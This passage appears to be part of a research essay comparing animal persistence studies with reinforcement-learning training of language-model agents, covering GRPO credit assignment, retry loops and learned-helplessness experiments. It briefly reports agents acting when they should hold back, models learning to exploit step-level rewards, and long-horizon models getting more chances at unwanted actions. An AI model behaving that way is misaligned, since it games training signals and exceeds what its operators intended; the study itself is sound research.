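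*AgentAbstain* (2026) covers more models and finds a similar weakness. It uses 263 pairs of tasks, each with one version in which the agent should act and one in which it should hold back. Across 17 models, average accuracy was 21 percentage points higher when the right response was to act. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5 per cent of pairs. The tasks that all 17 models got right made up 36 per cent of those that called for action, but only 9 per cent of those that called for holding back.

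A bias towards acting would lengthen episodes, because the agent would begin tasks it should decline. But a model could have this bias and still give up after one failed attempt. To measure persistence, a researcher has to let the agent try, fail and choose again, as Chen and colleagues did by planting obstacles.

### Loops in the software around the model

An agent can also repeat itself because of the program that runs the model. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could keep calling a model or a tool without an effective limit. Their software flagged 74 loops, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects.

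In one of the confirmed cases, a program requests a plan from a model and tries to convert the reply into a form it can use. If the conversion fails, the program discards the error and calls the model again, with no limit on retries, until a conversion succeeds. If the request stays the same, each call has the same chance of failing, because the model is frozen and carries nothing over from earlier calls, just as it carries nothing over between episodes. A log might show hundreds of retries, but the program's loop causes them, so they wouldn't indicate whether training had made the model persistent.

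In 26 of the 68 cases, the model and the program both contributed to the persistence, because the loop ended only when the model's output met some condition. One program, for example, kept going as long as the model asked for another web search. A model inclined to keep searching would prolong such a loop. A limit on the number of turns would stop it whatever the model did, but none of the 68 cases had a limit that worked.

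Hou and colleagues analysed the code without running it, so they can show that a loop could continue indefinitely but not how often one does. They also left out agents that make no progress for reasons not visible in the code, such as those in Chen and colleagues' experiment, which could have stopped before their step limit but often didn't.

This kind of persistence comes from the model's own choices, and it can be useful. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks can keep working through repeated attempts, which also gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

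To tell whether the model or the program around it kept an episode going, a researcher has to know what the program allowed the model to do at each step and what the model chose, not just the number of retries. Even then, the two influences are hard to separate completely, because the available options affect the model's choice, as they did when Chen and colleagues added a tool for handing blocked tasks to a person.

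## Reward for the whole episode instead of each attempt

A pigeon can get grain right after a single peck, but a coding agent in training usually gets one score for a whole episode, including any failed fixes. Whether that score teaches the agent to continue after failure depends on how the training algorithm uses it to credit particular actions.

### Schedules of reinforcement

A schedule of reinforcement is the rule that determines which responses earn a reward. Continuous reinforcement rewards every response, while intermittent reinforcement rewards only some. *What's in a Click?*, a review of research on animal training, gives the example of a variable-ratio 2 schedule, in which on average every second response is rewarded.

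*A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval schedules* defines the two main kinds of intermittent schedule. On a ratio schedule, reward depends only on the number of responses. A fixed ratio of ten rewards every tenth peck, while a random ratio rewards each peck with the same probability *q*, so on average one peck in 1/*q* is rewarded. On an interval schedule, reward becomes available after a delay, and the first response after that collects it.

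*Schedules of Reinforcement* (2015), a reissue of a book by Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner, recounts how Skinner came to use interval and ratio schedules. On an early interval schedule, a rat got a pellet for the first bar press at least a minute after the last pellet. Skinner was amazed that the rat pressed more. The ratio schedule came out of an attempt to keep the rate of pressing steady, and it produced a very different pattern.

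An agent trying to fix a bug is on something like a random-ratio schedule, since each fix has some chance of working. An agent waiting for a server to restart is on something closer to an interval schedule, because sending requests faster doesn't bring the server back sooner. In both cases, though, the agent gets a message after each attempt, and it gets a reward only in training, at the end of the episode.

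### One score for thousands of tokens

In outcome reward, a program scores only the final result, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. Many developers combine it with GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, the method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) that compares a group of runs at the same task. The advantage of run *i*, the number that sets how far training raises or lowers the probability of what the model wrote, is

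*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation,

where *r*ᵢ is the score of that run, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group.

Suppose two of eight runs succeed. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each successful run gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failed run gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) gives a shortcut. With *n*₊ successes and *n*₋ failures, the two values are √(*n*₋/*n*₊) and −√(*n*₊/*n*₋).

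| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each successful run | Advantage of each failed run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A success counts for most when it is rare, and a failure counts for most on a task that the model nearly always solves.

Every token the model wrote in a run gets that run's advantage. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that this follows from scoring only the outcome. The reward still to come is the same final score at every point in the run, and GRPO subtracts the same group average from it each time, so no token can come out ahead of another. A run may contain thousands of tokens. (The original version of GRPO also divides each run's contribution by its length, so a single token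 in a long run moves the weights less than one in a short run.)

### Credit for the failed attempts

Suppose one of the two successful runs consisted of nine failed fixes and a tenth that worked. The tokens of all ten attempts get +1.73, including those that began the second attempt after one error message and those that began the tenth after nine. Training therefore makes the model more likely to start another attempt when its context is full of failures, and the argument from trained persistence depends on this behaviour.

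The failed runs in the group contain retries too, and training makes those less likely. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so if all eight runs contained the same number of retries, the credit for retrying would cancel out. If both successful runs and three of the six failed ones contained one retry each, the total credit would be 2 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58 = +1.73. If one successful run and five failed ones did, it would be −1.15.

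The balance may often be negative. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) found higher retry rates in incorrect runs than in correct ones for all four models it tested on maths problems. It also followed Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, through training with a version of GRPO for tasks with several rounds of tool use. During that training, the total credit on tool calls was negative in most batches. One cause was that this version of GRPO gives long runs more weight, and failed runs tend to be long. That weighting alone turned the total from positive to negative in 73.6 per cent of batches.

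This is the best evidence against the idea that outcome reward trains persistence, but negative total credit doesn't necessarily make a model give up sooner. The effect depends on how the credit for retrying compares with the credit for stopping. Suppose an agent that has just failed a test succeeds one time in ten if it tries again and never if it stops. If the advantage is +1.73 for success and −0.58 for failure, trying again has an average advantage of 0.1 × 1.73 − 0.9 × 0.58 = −0.35, while stopping always has an advantage of −0.58. Because stopping has the lower advantage, training on average shifts probability from stopping to trying again. Mishra and colleagues explain that this holds generally because subtracting the same amount from the credit for every option available at a given point doesn't change the average update.

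Giving long runs extra weight can change this result, since trying again lengthens the run. A reward for stopping sensibly, for instance by telling the user what is in the way, can also change it. The essay *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* pointed out that some training environments offer no such reward. In those environments, the comparison favours persistence however rarely it works.

The training record in *When Credit Turns Against Tools* doesn't show a model giving up on tools either. The model kept calling them at a broadly stable rate, but a shrinking share of the calls ran successfully. The paper's remedy includes raising the credit on tool calls until its average is no longer negative, and it improved mean accuracy on six problem sets by 3.61 percentage points for that size of model. But the remedy also trained the model on successful calls from earlier runs and compared runs with and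 without tools, so the gain can't be attributed to the change in credit alone.

Outcome reward also strengthens steps that contributed nothing. If the third of nine failed fixes edited the wrong file, training makes that edit more likely too. Wang and colleagues similarly note that a search agent gets the same reward for a run full of redundant searches as for a direct one if both end with the right answer.

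In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often GRPO gives steps the wrong credit. They had a second language model split a model's answers to 500 maths problems into steps and judge each step without knowing whether the final answer was right. In correct answers, 6.6 per cent of the steps were wrong but received positive credit, while in incorrect answers, 51.5 per cent of the steps were right but received negative credit. The judge will have made some mistakes, but hardly enough to explain the gap between these rates.

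Rewarding the whole episode may reinforce more errors in agents that use tools. *rStar2-Agent* (2025), a report on training a model to solve maths problems with Python, tracked the share of tool calls that contained errors within correctly answered runs. Under ordinary GRPO, this share fell at first and then levelled off, at about 15 per cent for one model and 10 per cent for another. The researchers then sampled twice as many runs and kept half, choosing failed runs at random but favouring successful runs with fewer tool errors. With this change, the error rate kept falling and the answers became shorter, although the reward still depended only on the final answer. The models could therefore reach a lower error rate than they did under ordinary GRPO.

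### When every run fails

If all eight runs fail, every advantage is zero, so comparing them doesn't change the weights. A pigeon learns from an unrewarded peck because it expected grain. In GRPO, the only equivalent of that expectation is the results of the other runs, which also failed.

Groups like this are common. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Train Less, Learn More*, report that more than 35 per cent of problems produced no correct run when they trained two models of 1.5 and 7 billion weights. Yu and colleagues found groups with identical scores in 58.77 per cent of the steps of one training run, and the share rose as training went on. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, found that up to 80 per cent of prompts gave no signal when they trained models to use tools. The last two figures also include groups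 in which every run succeeded.

On a task the model solves 5 per cent of the time, about two-thirds of groups of eight contain no success (0.95⁸ = 0.66) and so leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Most of the rest contain one success, which gets +2.65, while each of the seven failures gets −0.38. If the one success came after a long struggle, training strongly reinforces struggling, and the many groups in which struggling achieved nothing do not weaken it.

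The behaviour can still change for reasons that don't depend on the failure. Updates from other tasks alter the same weights, and many versions of GRPO include a term that pulls the model back towards an earlier copy of itself.

### Algorithms with an expectation

PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) is an older method that GRPO was designed to simplify. It trains a second model, called a critic, to estimate how much reward will follow from any point in an episode. If the critic's estimate at the start was 0.8 and the run received a reward of 0, the difference is −0.8, even if every other run failed too. This is the same calculation as λ − V in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, and the negative result makes the behaviour less likely.

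The critic also learns from the failure. If its estimate moves 30 per cent of the way towards each result, successive failures produce signals of −0.8, −0.56 and −0.39. In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a fall in the estimate is a weakening of the response. In PPO, the estimate and the behaviour are separate, so the estimate could reach zero while the behaviour was still fairly common. Further failures would then do little to reduce the behaviour.

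A critic also allows different parts of a run to get different advantages. Suppose it estimates the chance of success at 0.8 before the first fix, 0.6 after that fix fails and 0.3 after a second fails, and then a third fix works. One simple way to calculate the advantage at each step is to subtract the estimate at that point from the final score. Another is to use the temporal-difference error, which is the change in the estimate from one step to the next. Mishra and colleagues derive both. For comparison, the first row below gives the GRPO figures for a group with the same average of 0.8, before dividing by the standard deviation.

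| Method | First fix (failed) | Second fix (failed) | Third fix (worked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Critic, final score minus estimate | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| Critic, change in estimate | −0.2 | −0.3 | +0.7 |

A failed fix resembles an unrewarded peck only in the last row. In the middle row, the second fix earns more than the first because the run succeeded from a less promising position. A critic can therefore reward persistence even more than GRPO does. The figures also depend on how accurate the critic's estimates are.

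Failure therefore produces no negative training signal in GRPO when every episode in a group fails, but it does in PPO when the critic expected success. Whether a particular agent differs from animals in this way depends on how its developer trained it.

### Getting a signal from groups that fail

Even within the GRPO family, several methods avoid the zero. Zhang and colleagues first run extra attempts at a problem that every run in the group failed, and stop when one succeeds. If none does, they replace the group's average with an estimate that never reaches zero. The estimate adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the results, so no successes in eight runs gives (0 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.1. Each failed run then scores below this estimate, and training makes it less likely. Of the methods described here, this comes closest to extinction, because lack of success alone weakens what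 the model did, including every sensible step in those runs.

*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes a reward that ranks failed runs by how close they came to success. Even when every run in a group fails, training makes the model more likely to do what the better runs did. If the task were impossible, the agent would still learn to repeat what it did in the runs that came closest.

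Giving the model part of the answer changes the problem instead of the scoring. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) starts the model partway through a correct solution and adjusts how much it gets so that about half of all runs succeed. This help shrinks to nothing by the end of training. Accuracy on hard maths problems was 2.1 times that of ordinary GRPO for a model with 0.6 billion weights, and 1.6 times for one with 1.7 billion, using the same amount of computation if some preparatory runs are not counted. The answers were also roughly half as long. The model failed less often because it learned to solve these problems, so the method doesn't help when a task has no solution.

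### Ratio schedules also reward a series of responses

A pigeon on a fixed ratio of ten gets grain only after every tenth peck. This looks very similar to the situation of a coding agent whose tenth fix works, so reward for a series of responses can't by itself distinguish models from animals.

In 1945, Mowrer and Jones suggested that a rewarded series of responses becomes a single functional unit, an idea taken up in *The Role of Response-Unit Formation in the Operant Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect*, a McMaster University thesis. If so, ten pecks under a ratio of ten are equivalent to one peck under continuous reinforcement, and the bird should make ten times as many pecks in extinction without being any more persistent. Mowrer and Jones found that animals did respond more after larger ratios, but the increase was smaller than predicted, and the shortfall grew with the ratio.

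Later results are also mixed. In *A hierarchical response-unit analysis of resistance to extinction*, rats learned to approach a food tray a fixed number of times for each reward. When training came in separate trials, the length of the unit did not affect how many units the rats completed in extinction, which is what the hypothesis requires. But when the rats could respond freely, they completed more units if the units were longer. *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* concludes that sequences of two responses can work as a unit, but that the evidence on longer sequences is inconsistent or points to individual responses. It also notes Catania's view that there is no reason to think a reward strengthens only the last response before it.

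GRPO by definition treats the whole run as one unit of credit, whether it has ten tokens or ten thousand. The model still chooses each token separately and can leave the earlier path at any point, so the run isn't a unit of behaviour. In animals, experimenters have to find out how credit spreads over a sequence, and this seems to vary with the length of the sequence and how they train it.

Earlier responses also contribute differently to the reward. A fixed ratio of ten requires ten pecks, so the first nine are necessary to get the grain. An agent's nine failed fixes may have narrowed down the fault, or a better first fix might have made them unnecessary, but the score is the same either way. A random ratio is closer to the agent's case in this respect, since any peck could have been the one that produced the grain.

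### Step-level rewards

Some developers score parts of an episode as well as its result, but this doesn't always bring training closer to the pigeon's situation. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO in which a separate model scores every step of a solution. The scores are adjusted for the group's average and spread, and a token's advantage is the sum of the adjusted scores for its own step and all later ones. Suppose three failed attempts have adjusted scores of −0.5 each and a successful fourth has +2. Their advantages are +0.5, +1.0, +1.5 and +2.0, so the failed attempts still get positive credit because a success followed them. If the fourth attempt also fails and scores −0.5, the advantages are −2.0, −1.5, −1.0 and −0.5, so the first attempt is penalized most.

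Other step-level rewards don't measure progress. In *Agent World Model* (2026), a tool call in the wrong format immediately ends the run with a reward of −1, but a correctly formatted command that fails for the tenth time gets no such penalty.

A step-level reward can also reinforce persistence directly. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) gives +1 for success and −1 for failure, and adds 0.1 for each round of valid tool calls, capped at 1 to stop the model from piling up meaningless calls. In a group of eight failures, four with two rounds of calls and four with ten, the totals are −0.8 and 0 with the bonus at full strength, so GRPO gives the short failures an advantage of −1 and the long ones +1. This trains the model toward longer failures, whereas under plain outcome reward all eight would score the same and the group would give no training signal.

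Step-level scores can have the opposite effect if they track progress. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) scores each step of a maths solution by how much it changes the model's confidence in the answer, and reports higher accuracy than ordinary GRPO with substantially shorter reasoning. Shorter reasoning in maths may not mean fewer retries in an agent. *rStar2-Agent* avoided step-level rewards on the grounds that they need careful tuning and that models learn to exploit them.

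### What would partial reinforcement mean for a model?

The partial-reinforcement extinction effect concerns behaviour that was rewarded only some of the time. In a language-model agent, partial reinforcement could mean failed attempts within a rewarded episode or failed episodes among rewarded ones, and the two affect training differently.

Failed attempts within a rewarded episode are the better match for theories that rely on memory, such as Capaldi's. *Avian Emotions*, a review of fear and frustration in birds, notes that short-term memory traces can be enough when trials follow each other closely. An agent's failures stay in its context word for word. If training rewards runs in which the model acted on a context full of error messages, a blocked task after release will resemble situations from training.

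What the model learns to do in that situation depends on what worked in training. In the text game of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, a reward could also follow several failures. Reinforcement learning made some models stay with the failing key longer and others drop it sooner.

Training that mixes failed episodes with rewarded ones resembles the classic runway experiments. *Individual differences in proactive interference in rats (Rattus Norvegicus)* describes one in which rats ran down an alley twice a day for ten days and found food on half the trials, in an irregular order. Under both Amsel's and Capaldi's theories, the partial reinforcement extinction effect depends on a feeling or a memory lasting from an unrewarded trial into the next. A model that starts each training episode from a fresh context carries nothing over, so neither theory gives a reason to expect the effect in such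 a model.

Continuous reinforcement also doesn't carry over well to GRPO. If every run at a task succeeds, all the advantages are zero, and success no longer makes the behaviour more likely, so the reward is no longer reinforcement by the definition used for animals. If an experimenter compared an agent rewarded in every episode with one rewarded in half of them, GRPO would have trained only the second.

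Even in animals, whether partial reward slows extinction can depend on what the experimenter holds constant. *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* did not find the effect in two experiments with mice that controlled for the rate of reward over time. A mouse rewarded on half of its trials normally also gets less food per minute of the cue, and that may be part of what slows extinction. GRPO doesn't take time into account, so the same control would be meaningless there.

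A fair test would separate two kinds of partial reinforcement, failed attempts within rewarded episodes and episodes that go unrewarded. To test the first kind, two copies of a model could train on different tasks, with each copy succeeding in half of its episodes. One copy would solve its tasks on the first attempt or not at all, while the other would usually need about five attempts to succeed. If the second copy then made more attempts at an impossible task, the cause would be the failed attempts within rewarded episodes, since both copies had the same share of failed episodes. The second kind could be tested by changing the share of successful episodes while keeping the number of attempts the same.

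## What effort costs an animal and a model

Eisenberger's theory of learned industriousness explains persistence as a change in how unpleasant effort feels, so it applies only to learners that find effort unpleasant to begin with. A pigeon pecking a key that no longer delivers food uses energy, may tire, and could be looking for food elsewhere. A coding agent trying its eleventh fix also uses energy and time, but the company running it pays for both.

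### Four kinds of effort cost

Researchers use "effort cost" for the energy an activity takes, the fatigue it causes, how unpleasant it feels, and the value of whatever else one could be doing. These often rise together, so they are easy to confuse.

Energy is the easiest to measure. *Using metabolic energy to quantify the subjective value of physical effort* reports a study that calculated people's energy use in joules from the air they breathed out, then inferred how much they minded using it from their choices between risky options. Mental work uses surprisingly little energy. According to Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau, in *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*, the brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, but around 80 per cent of that goes to maintaining its baseline state. The part that varies with mental demand is therefore about 4 per cent of the body's total.

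Fatigue is a drop in the capacity to continue, caused by work already done. *Learned industriousness* cites an experiment in which long bouts of mental arithmetic made students worse at detecting signals. But *More Effort, Less Fatigue* argues that people who find a task interesting can work harder at it and tire less.

When most people call a task an effort, they mean that it feels unpleasant. David, Vassena and Bijleveld analysed data from 358 tasks and 4,670 people and found a strong link between mental effort and negative feelings, according to Simply Psychology's summary, *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Association Between Mental Effort and Negative Affect*. Grund, Roelle and Schmid reply in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?* that it is premature to conclude from this that mental effort is inherently aversive. The link was between one questionnaire item on effort and another on frustration.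 In *Mental effort and discomfort*, people rated both during a memory task. Their effort ratings tended to fall as the task went on while their discomfort ratings rose, and only discomfort predicted whether they were willing to do the task again.

The opportunity cost of an activity is the value of the next best one. *When do we experience effort?* gives the example of someone who reads a difficult book, worth 10 units to them, instead of watching television, worth 5. Reading feels like an effort. Half an hour later the book has become gripping and is worth 15, and reading no longer feels like an effort. The opportunity cost is still 5, so it can't explain the feeling alone.

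Otto and colleagues raise a similar difficulty using the N-back task, in which people watch a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. People find the task more effortful as N rises. Daydreaming is presumably worth as much when N is 2 as when it is 3, so the opportunity cost should be the same, unless the harder version leaves less capacity for daydreaming during the task. Otto and colleagues compare several explanations and find no agreement on where the cost of mental effort comes from.

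### When animals avoid effort and when they seek it

Clark Hull formalised the law of least effort in 1943. If two actions have earned the same reward equally often, an animal gradually learns to choose the one that takes less effort. Rats generally take the shorter of two runways and press the lighter of two levers. Even with a single lever, they reduce how hard they press towards the minimum force that works.

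The law covers only equal rewards, and animals will work harder for larger ones. *Intersection of effort and risk* describes starlings that could walk to small rewards or fly to larger ones. The birds switched between walking and flying in a way that maximised their net energy gain.

*Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (Kool, McGuire and colleagues, 2010) tested whether people avoid mental work. *Is it cognitive effort you measure?* repeated one of its six experiments. Participants saw a number whose colour told them to judge either whether it was odd or even, or whether it was above 5. For each trial, they chose one of two balls on the screen. The task switched with a probability of 0.9 if they chose one ball and 0.1 if they chose the other. Switching is demanding, and Kool's participants preferred the ball with fewer switches. *Need for cognition moderates the relief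 of avoiding cognitive effort* notes that this preference remained when Kool and colleagues matched the options for time and likely errors, which suggests that participants were not simply avoiding delay or mistakes.

People can strongly prefer the easier of two tasks. In *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice*, which used a different pair of tasks, 46 of 50 participants chose the easier one more often, and on average participants chose it on 86.7 per cent of trials. People will also give up money or accept physical pain to avoid the hardest versions of the N-back task.

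Animals and people sometimes seek out effort. Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018), in *The Effort Paradox*, point out that many species will work for food even when they could get identical food without working. In people, a personality trait called need for cognition predicts who will choose demanding mental work and ask for less in return. *Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models* found that a quarter of its participants kept sorting numbers when it earned them no extra money. Some told the researchers that they liked the task, wanted to stay in practice or didn't want to sit idle. These people may still have found sorting effortful, but less unpleasant than being bored.

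### How reward could make effort less unpleasant

Learned industriousness offers one explanation of why some individuals mind effort less than others. It has four steps:

1. Effort produces a sensation that is normally unpleasant.
2. The animal works hard and receives a reward.
3. After enough pairings, the sensation of effort itself becomes somewhat rewarding, as a bell does when food regularly follows it, so effort is less unpleasant than before.
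4. Different tasks produce similar sensations, so the animal also works harder at tasks for which it was never rewarded.

Eisenberger expects the last step to be only partial. Children who had earned points for reading accurately later drew and wrote more accurately, and those rewarded for reading fast later wrote faster.

In 1989, Eisenberger and colleagues tested the whole sequence in rats. The rats first chose repeatedly between two compartments, one where a hard lever press earned two food pellets and one where a light press earned one. Next, some rats ran back and forth in a runway and got food after every round trip, while others got it after every fifth. Each rat in the yoked groups received food at the same times as a running partner but did not have to run for it. All the rats then returned to the levers and made eight choices per session for 12 sessions.

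The rats that had run five round trips for each reward chose the hard press much more often than before, throughout all 12 sessions. The other three groups did not change. The yoked rats rule out the timing of the food as an explanation, and running is different enough from pressing that practice on the test does not explain the result either. But the hard press still earned more food, so this experiment measured willingness to work for reward, not persistence after reward had stopped.

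Other experiments did measure persistence. Wenrich and colleagues gave some rats food for every run down an alley and others food for every fifteenth run, then trained them all to press a lever with food for each press. When the lever stopped delivering food, the rats that had needed 15 runs pressed it more. Effort may have become less unpleasant for them, but they had also had far more practice at continuing after an unrewarded run.

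In one experiment, a group of students solved difficult anagrams but failed on some. Each student in a second group was paired with one from the first, and got an easy anagram wherever the partner had succeeded and an unsolvable one wherever the partner had failed. Both groups therefore had the same pattern of success and failure, but only the first had worked hard for its successes. The first group then persisted longer on perceptual problems that had no solution.

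Eisenberger takes this as evidence that rewarded effort matters, and it is, but another explanation is that the yoked students had learned that they would never solve an anagram they couldn't solve at once, while the others had learned that a hard problem may still have an answer. It was therefore reasonable for the yoked students to give up sooner, whether or not either group found effort more unpleasant. A more recent experiment, *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value*, avoids part of this problem by rewarding effort instead of success. It used cardiovascular responses to measure how hard 121 people were working, paid them accordingly, and later let them choose among maths tasks that they knew would earn nothing. *The pleasure of effort* cites this line of work as evidence that people can learn to approach effort even without an immediate external benefit.

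A related prediction has had mixed results. If effort adds value, an animal might prefer a signal or reward it had to work harder to get. Researchers call this the work-ethic effect. Inzlicht and colleagues cite reports of something like it in rats, pigeons, starlings and locusts. When Vasconcelos and colleagues failed to find it in pigeons, Zentall and Singer suggested that the birds had needed more training. Vasconcelos and colleagues then gave birds at least 60 further sessions in each of two experiments (*Extensive training is insufficient to produce the work-ethic effect in pigeons*, 2009). In neither experiment did the birds significantly prefer what followed high effort.

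This does not refute learned industriousness. The work-ethic effect is about how much an animal values what it worked for, while learned industriousness is about the work itself. An animal could come to mind hard pecking less without caring more about what the pecking produced. But pairing effort with reward evidently doesn't make everything connected with the effort more attractive, even after long training. Anyone who uses the theory to explain an AI agent's behaviour should likewise distinguish a change in how the agent values the work from a change in how it values the result.

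### What counts as effort for a model

A language model's closest equivalent to effort is generating tokens. This uses electricity and chip time, so a long episode can cost the operator many times as much as a short one. That expense affects the model's weights only if the training objective or the limits on a run account for it.

With outcome reward, GRPO gives a bug fix that took 70 steps the same advantage as one in the same group that took 10, even if the longer run used seven times as much electricity. By contrast, a rat that could reach the same reward by a long route or a short one would gradually shift to the short one.

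A limit on steps can penalize wasted effort indirectly. If the software ends every run at 80 steps and scores unfinished runs as failures, an agent that wastes steps will sometimes run out, and training will make the waste less likely. But the limit doesn't penalize waste on tasks the agent finishes well within 80 steps. A length penalty, which subtracts from the reward for each token or step, penalizes extra work on every task.

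Of the four costs of effort in animals, opportunity cost applies best to agents, but only when an agent has a limited number of steps. Steps it spends on one approach are then unavailable for another. Without a limit, working on one task does not prevent a model from working on others, since the operator can run more copies. The operator could have used the chips to serve another customer, but neither that loss nor the electricity bill affects the model's weights.

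Models have a weaker counterpart to animal fatigue. A model may do worse late in a long episode because its context has become long or full of failed commands. Starting a fresh context will help, but waiting an hour won't, so the effect doesn't build up over a day's work.

One theory of mental effort does have a close match in training. In the account that Otto and colleagues call information-theoretic, effort grows with the distance between what someone would do by default and what they actually do. If *p*₀ gives the default probabilities of the available actions and *p* the new ones, the distance is

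Σₐ *p*(*a*) log [*p*(*a*) / *p*₀(*a*)].

Many versions of GRPO include a penalty that keeps a model close to an earlier copy of itself, and that penalty is this same quantity or an estimate of it. For example, an agent might by default retry after 90 per cent of failures and stop after the other 10 per cent. Keeping those habits incurs no penalty, while moving to 50 per cent each incurs a penalty of 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 with natural logarithms. Because the penalty is for changing the habit, this agent is penalised less for persisting than for giving up.

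Only some steps of learned industriousness apply fully to a model. Training can reward a model after long effort, but unless the objective penalises effort, there is no aversion for the reward to reduce. If training uses a critic, something like a secondary reward can develop. When success often follows a string of failed fixes, the critic's estimate of future reward in that situation rises, and steps that lead there earn a higher advantage. This happens whether or not the steps were ever penalised, and the developer normally deploys the model without the critic. A model uses the same weights for every task, so a habit of trying again learned on code could appear in other work through ordinary generalisation, without any change in how effort feels.

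### Could human text supply the aversion?

Language models learn from text written by people, who complain about tedious work, take shortcuts and give up. A model that has learned to continue such text might choose the easier of two tasks even if its training never penalised effort and it feels nothing. It would then behave as if effort were unpleasant, and rewarding it for hard work might weaken that tendency roughly as Eisenberger describes.

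This is possible, but the size and even the direction of the effect are hard to predict, because people also write a great deal in praise of hard work. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, gave six kinds of reasoning problem to two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. The models wrote longer reasoning for problems on which people had taken longer, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.91 depending on the task and model. This similarity doesn't settle whether models avoid effort either, because a model could write longer reasoning for hard problems without tending to avoid them, just as someone who loves long division takes longer over large numbers.

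Hu and Wang also cite a finding that makes human text a less likely source of the resemblance. Models trained to imitate another model's reasoning matched human response times less well (average correlation 0.34) than the models they imitated (0.64), which had learned to reason by reinforcement learning. On arithmetic, the two models wrote about as much at the high effort setting as at the low one. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting acts as an upper limit and that training had already fixed how much the models write.

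Better evidence would come from giving a model the choice that Kool and colleagues gave people. The two options should earn the same reward, take the same number of tokens and lead to errors equally often, but differ in how frequently the task switches. The experimenter should swap their names and positions, since a model may favour whichever comes first. If the model still preferred the option with fewer switches, and kept choosing it when it earned less reward than the other, it would be acting as if effort were worth avoiding. Complaints about the work would not be enough, because a model can write a complaint and then do the work.

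If the preference comes from human text, it should appear before any reinforcement learning, when no length penalty could have caused it. It should also be weaker in a model trained on text without descriptions of tiresome work. Small models would make that comparison practical, though they might not show a preference that larger ones have.

### A model that learned to avoid a charge

*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) shows what happens when an experimenter deliberately adds a cost to training. The design comes from Seligman and Maier's study of learned helplessness. One dog in each pair could end electric shocks by pressing a panel with its head, while its yoked partner received the same shocks and had a panel that did nothing. A day later, most of the yoked dogs failed to learn to escape shock by jumping a low barrier, while the dogs that had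 controlled the shocks learned normally.

Schulz paired identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, in a game where each copy answered A or B on two successive turns. One copy in each pair received a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 after answering B and then A, and with probability 0.1 after anything else. The yoked copy received the same reward as its partner, regardless of its own answers. To represent the dogs' effort in pressing the panel, Schulz subtracted 0.2 from a copy's reward whenever its first answer was B.

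In the table, *r* is the partner's average reward, and the counts cover eight pairs with 4,096 episodes for each kind of copy.

| Answers | Average net reward, copy in control | Average net reward, yoked copy | Episodes, copies in control | Episodes, yoked copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, then A | 0.7 | *r* − 0.2 | 4,039 | 634 |
| A, then A | 0.1 | *r* | 23 | 2,369 |
| A, then B | 0.1 | *r* | 34 with the row below | 1,093 with the row below |
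| B, then B | −0.1 | *r* − 0.2 | | |

All the copies started from a model trained to answer B and then A. The copies in control kept giving that answer despite the penalty, because the reward for it was much larger. For the yoked copies, the penalty was the only consequence of any answer, and they mostly stopped answering B then A. Neither answering A twice nor answering A then B was penalised. The yoked copies may have favoured A twice because they already tended to answer A on the second turn.

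A and B are single tokens that take the same amount of computation to write, so the shift towards A has a different cause from a rat settling on the lighter of two levers, though it looks much like it. B was worse only because Schulz subtracted 0.2 for it, and a penalty on A should have taught the yoked copies to avoid A. The main comparisons did not include yoked copies without the penalty, so some of the shift could be random drift, though random rewards would not consistently push the copies towards A.

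Schulz then cleared everything except the weights and trained both copies in each pair on a version of the game with new answer tokens. The copies that had been in control learned faster in all eight pairs. Averaged over the early and later measurements, their expected net reward rose 4.02 percentage points more than that of their yoked partners (95 per cent interval 2.76 to 5.16). By 16 updates, the two groups had reached about the same level.

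The yoked dogs did worse than dogs that had received no shocks, but the yoked copies did no worse than copies that had had no reward learning in the first game. When Schulz compared the two kinds of copies on eight further starting models, the yoked copies improved by 0.56 points more, a difference small enough to be chance. The copies in control improved by 3.81 points more than the copies without reward learning. Much of this advantage came from practice, since copies trained to imitate the answers of the copies in control, without their rewards, improved by 3.35 points more than the copies without reward learning.

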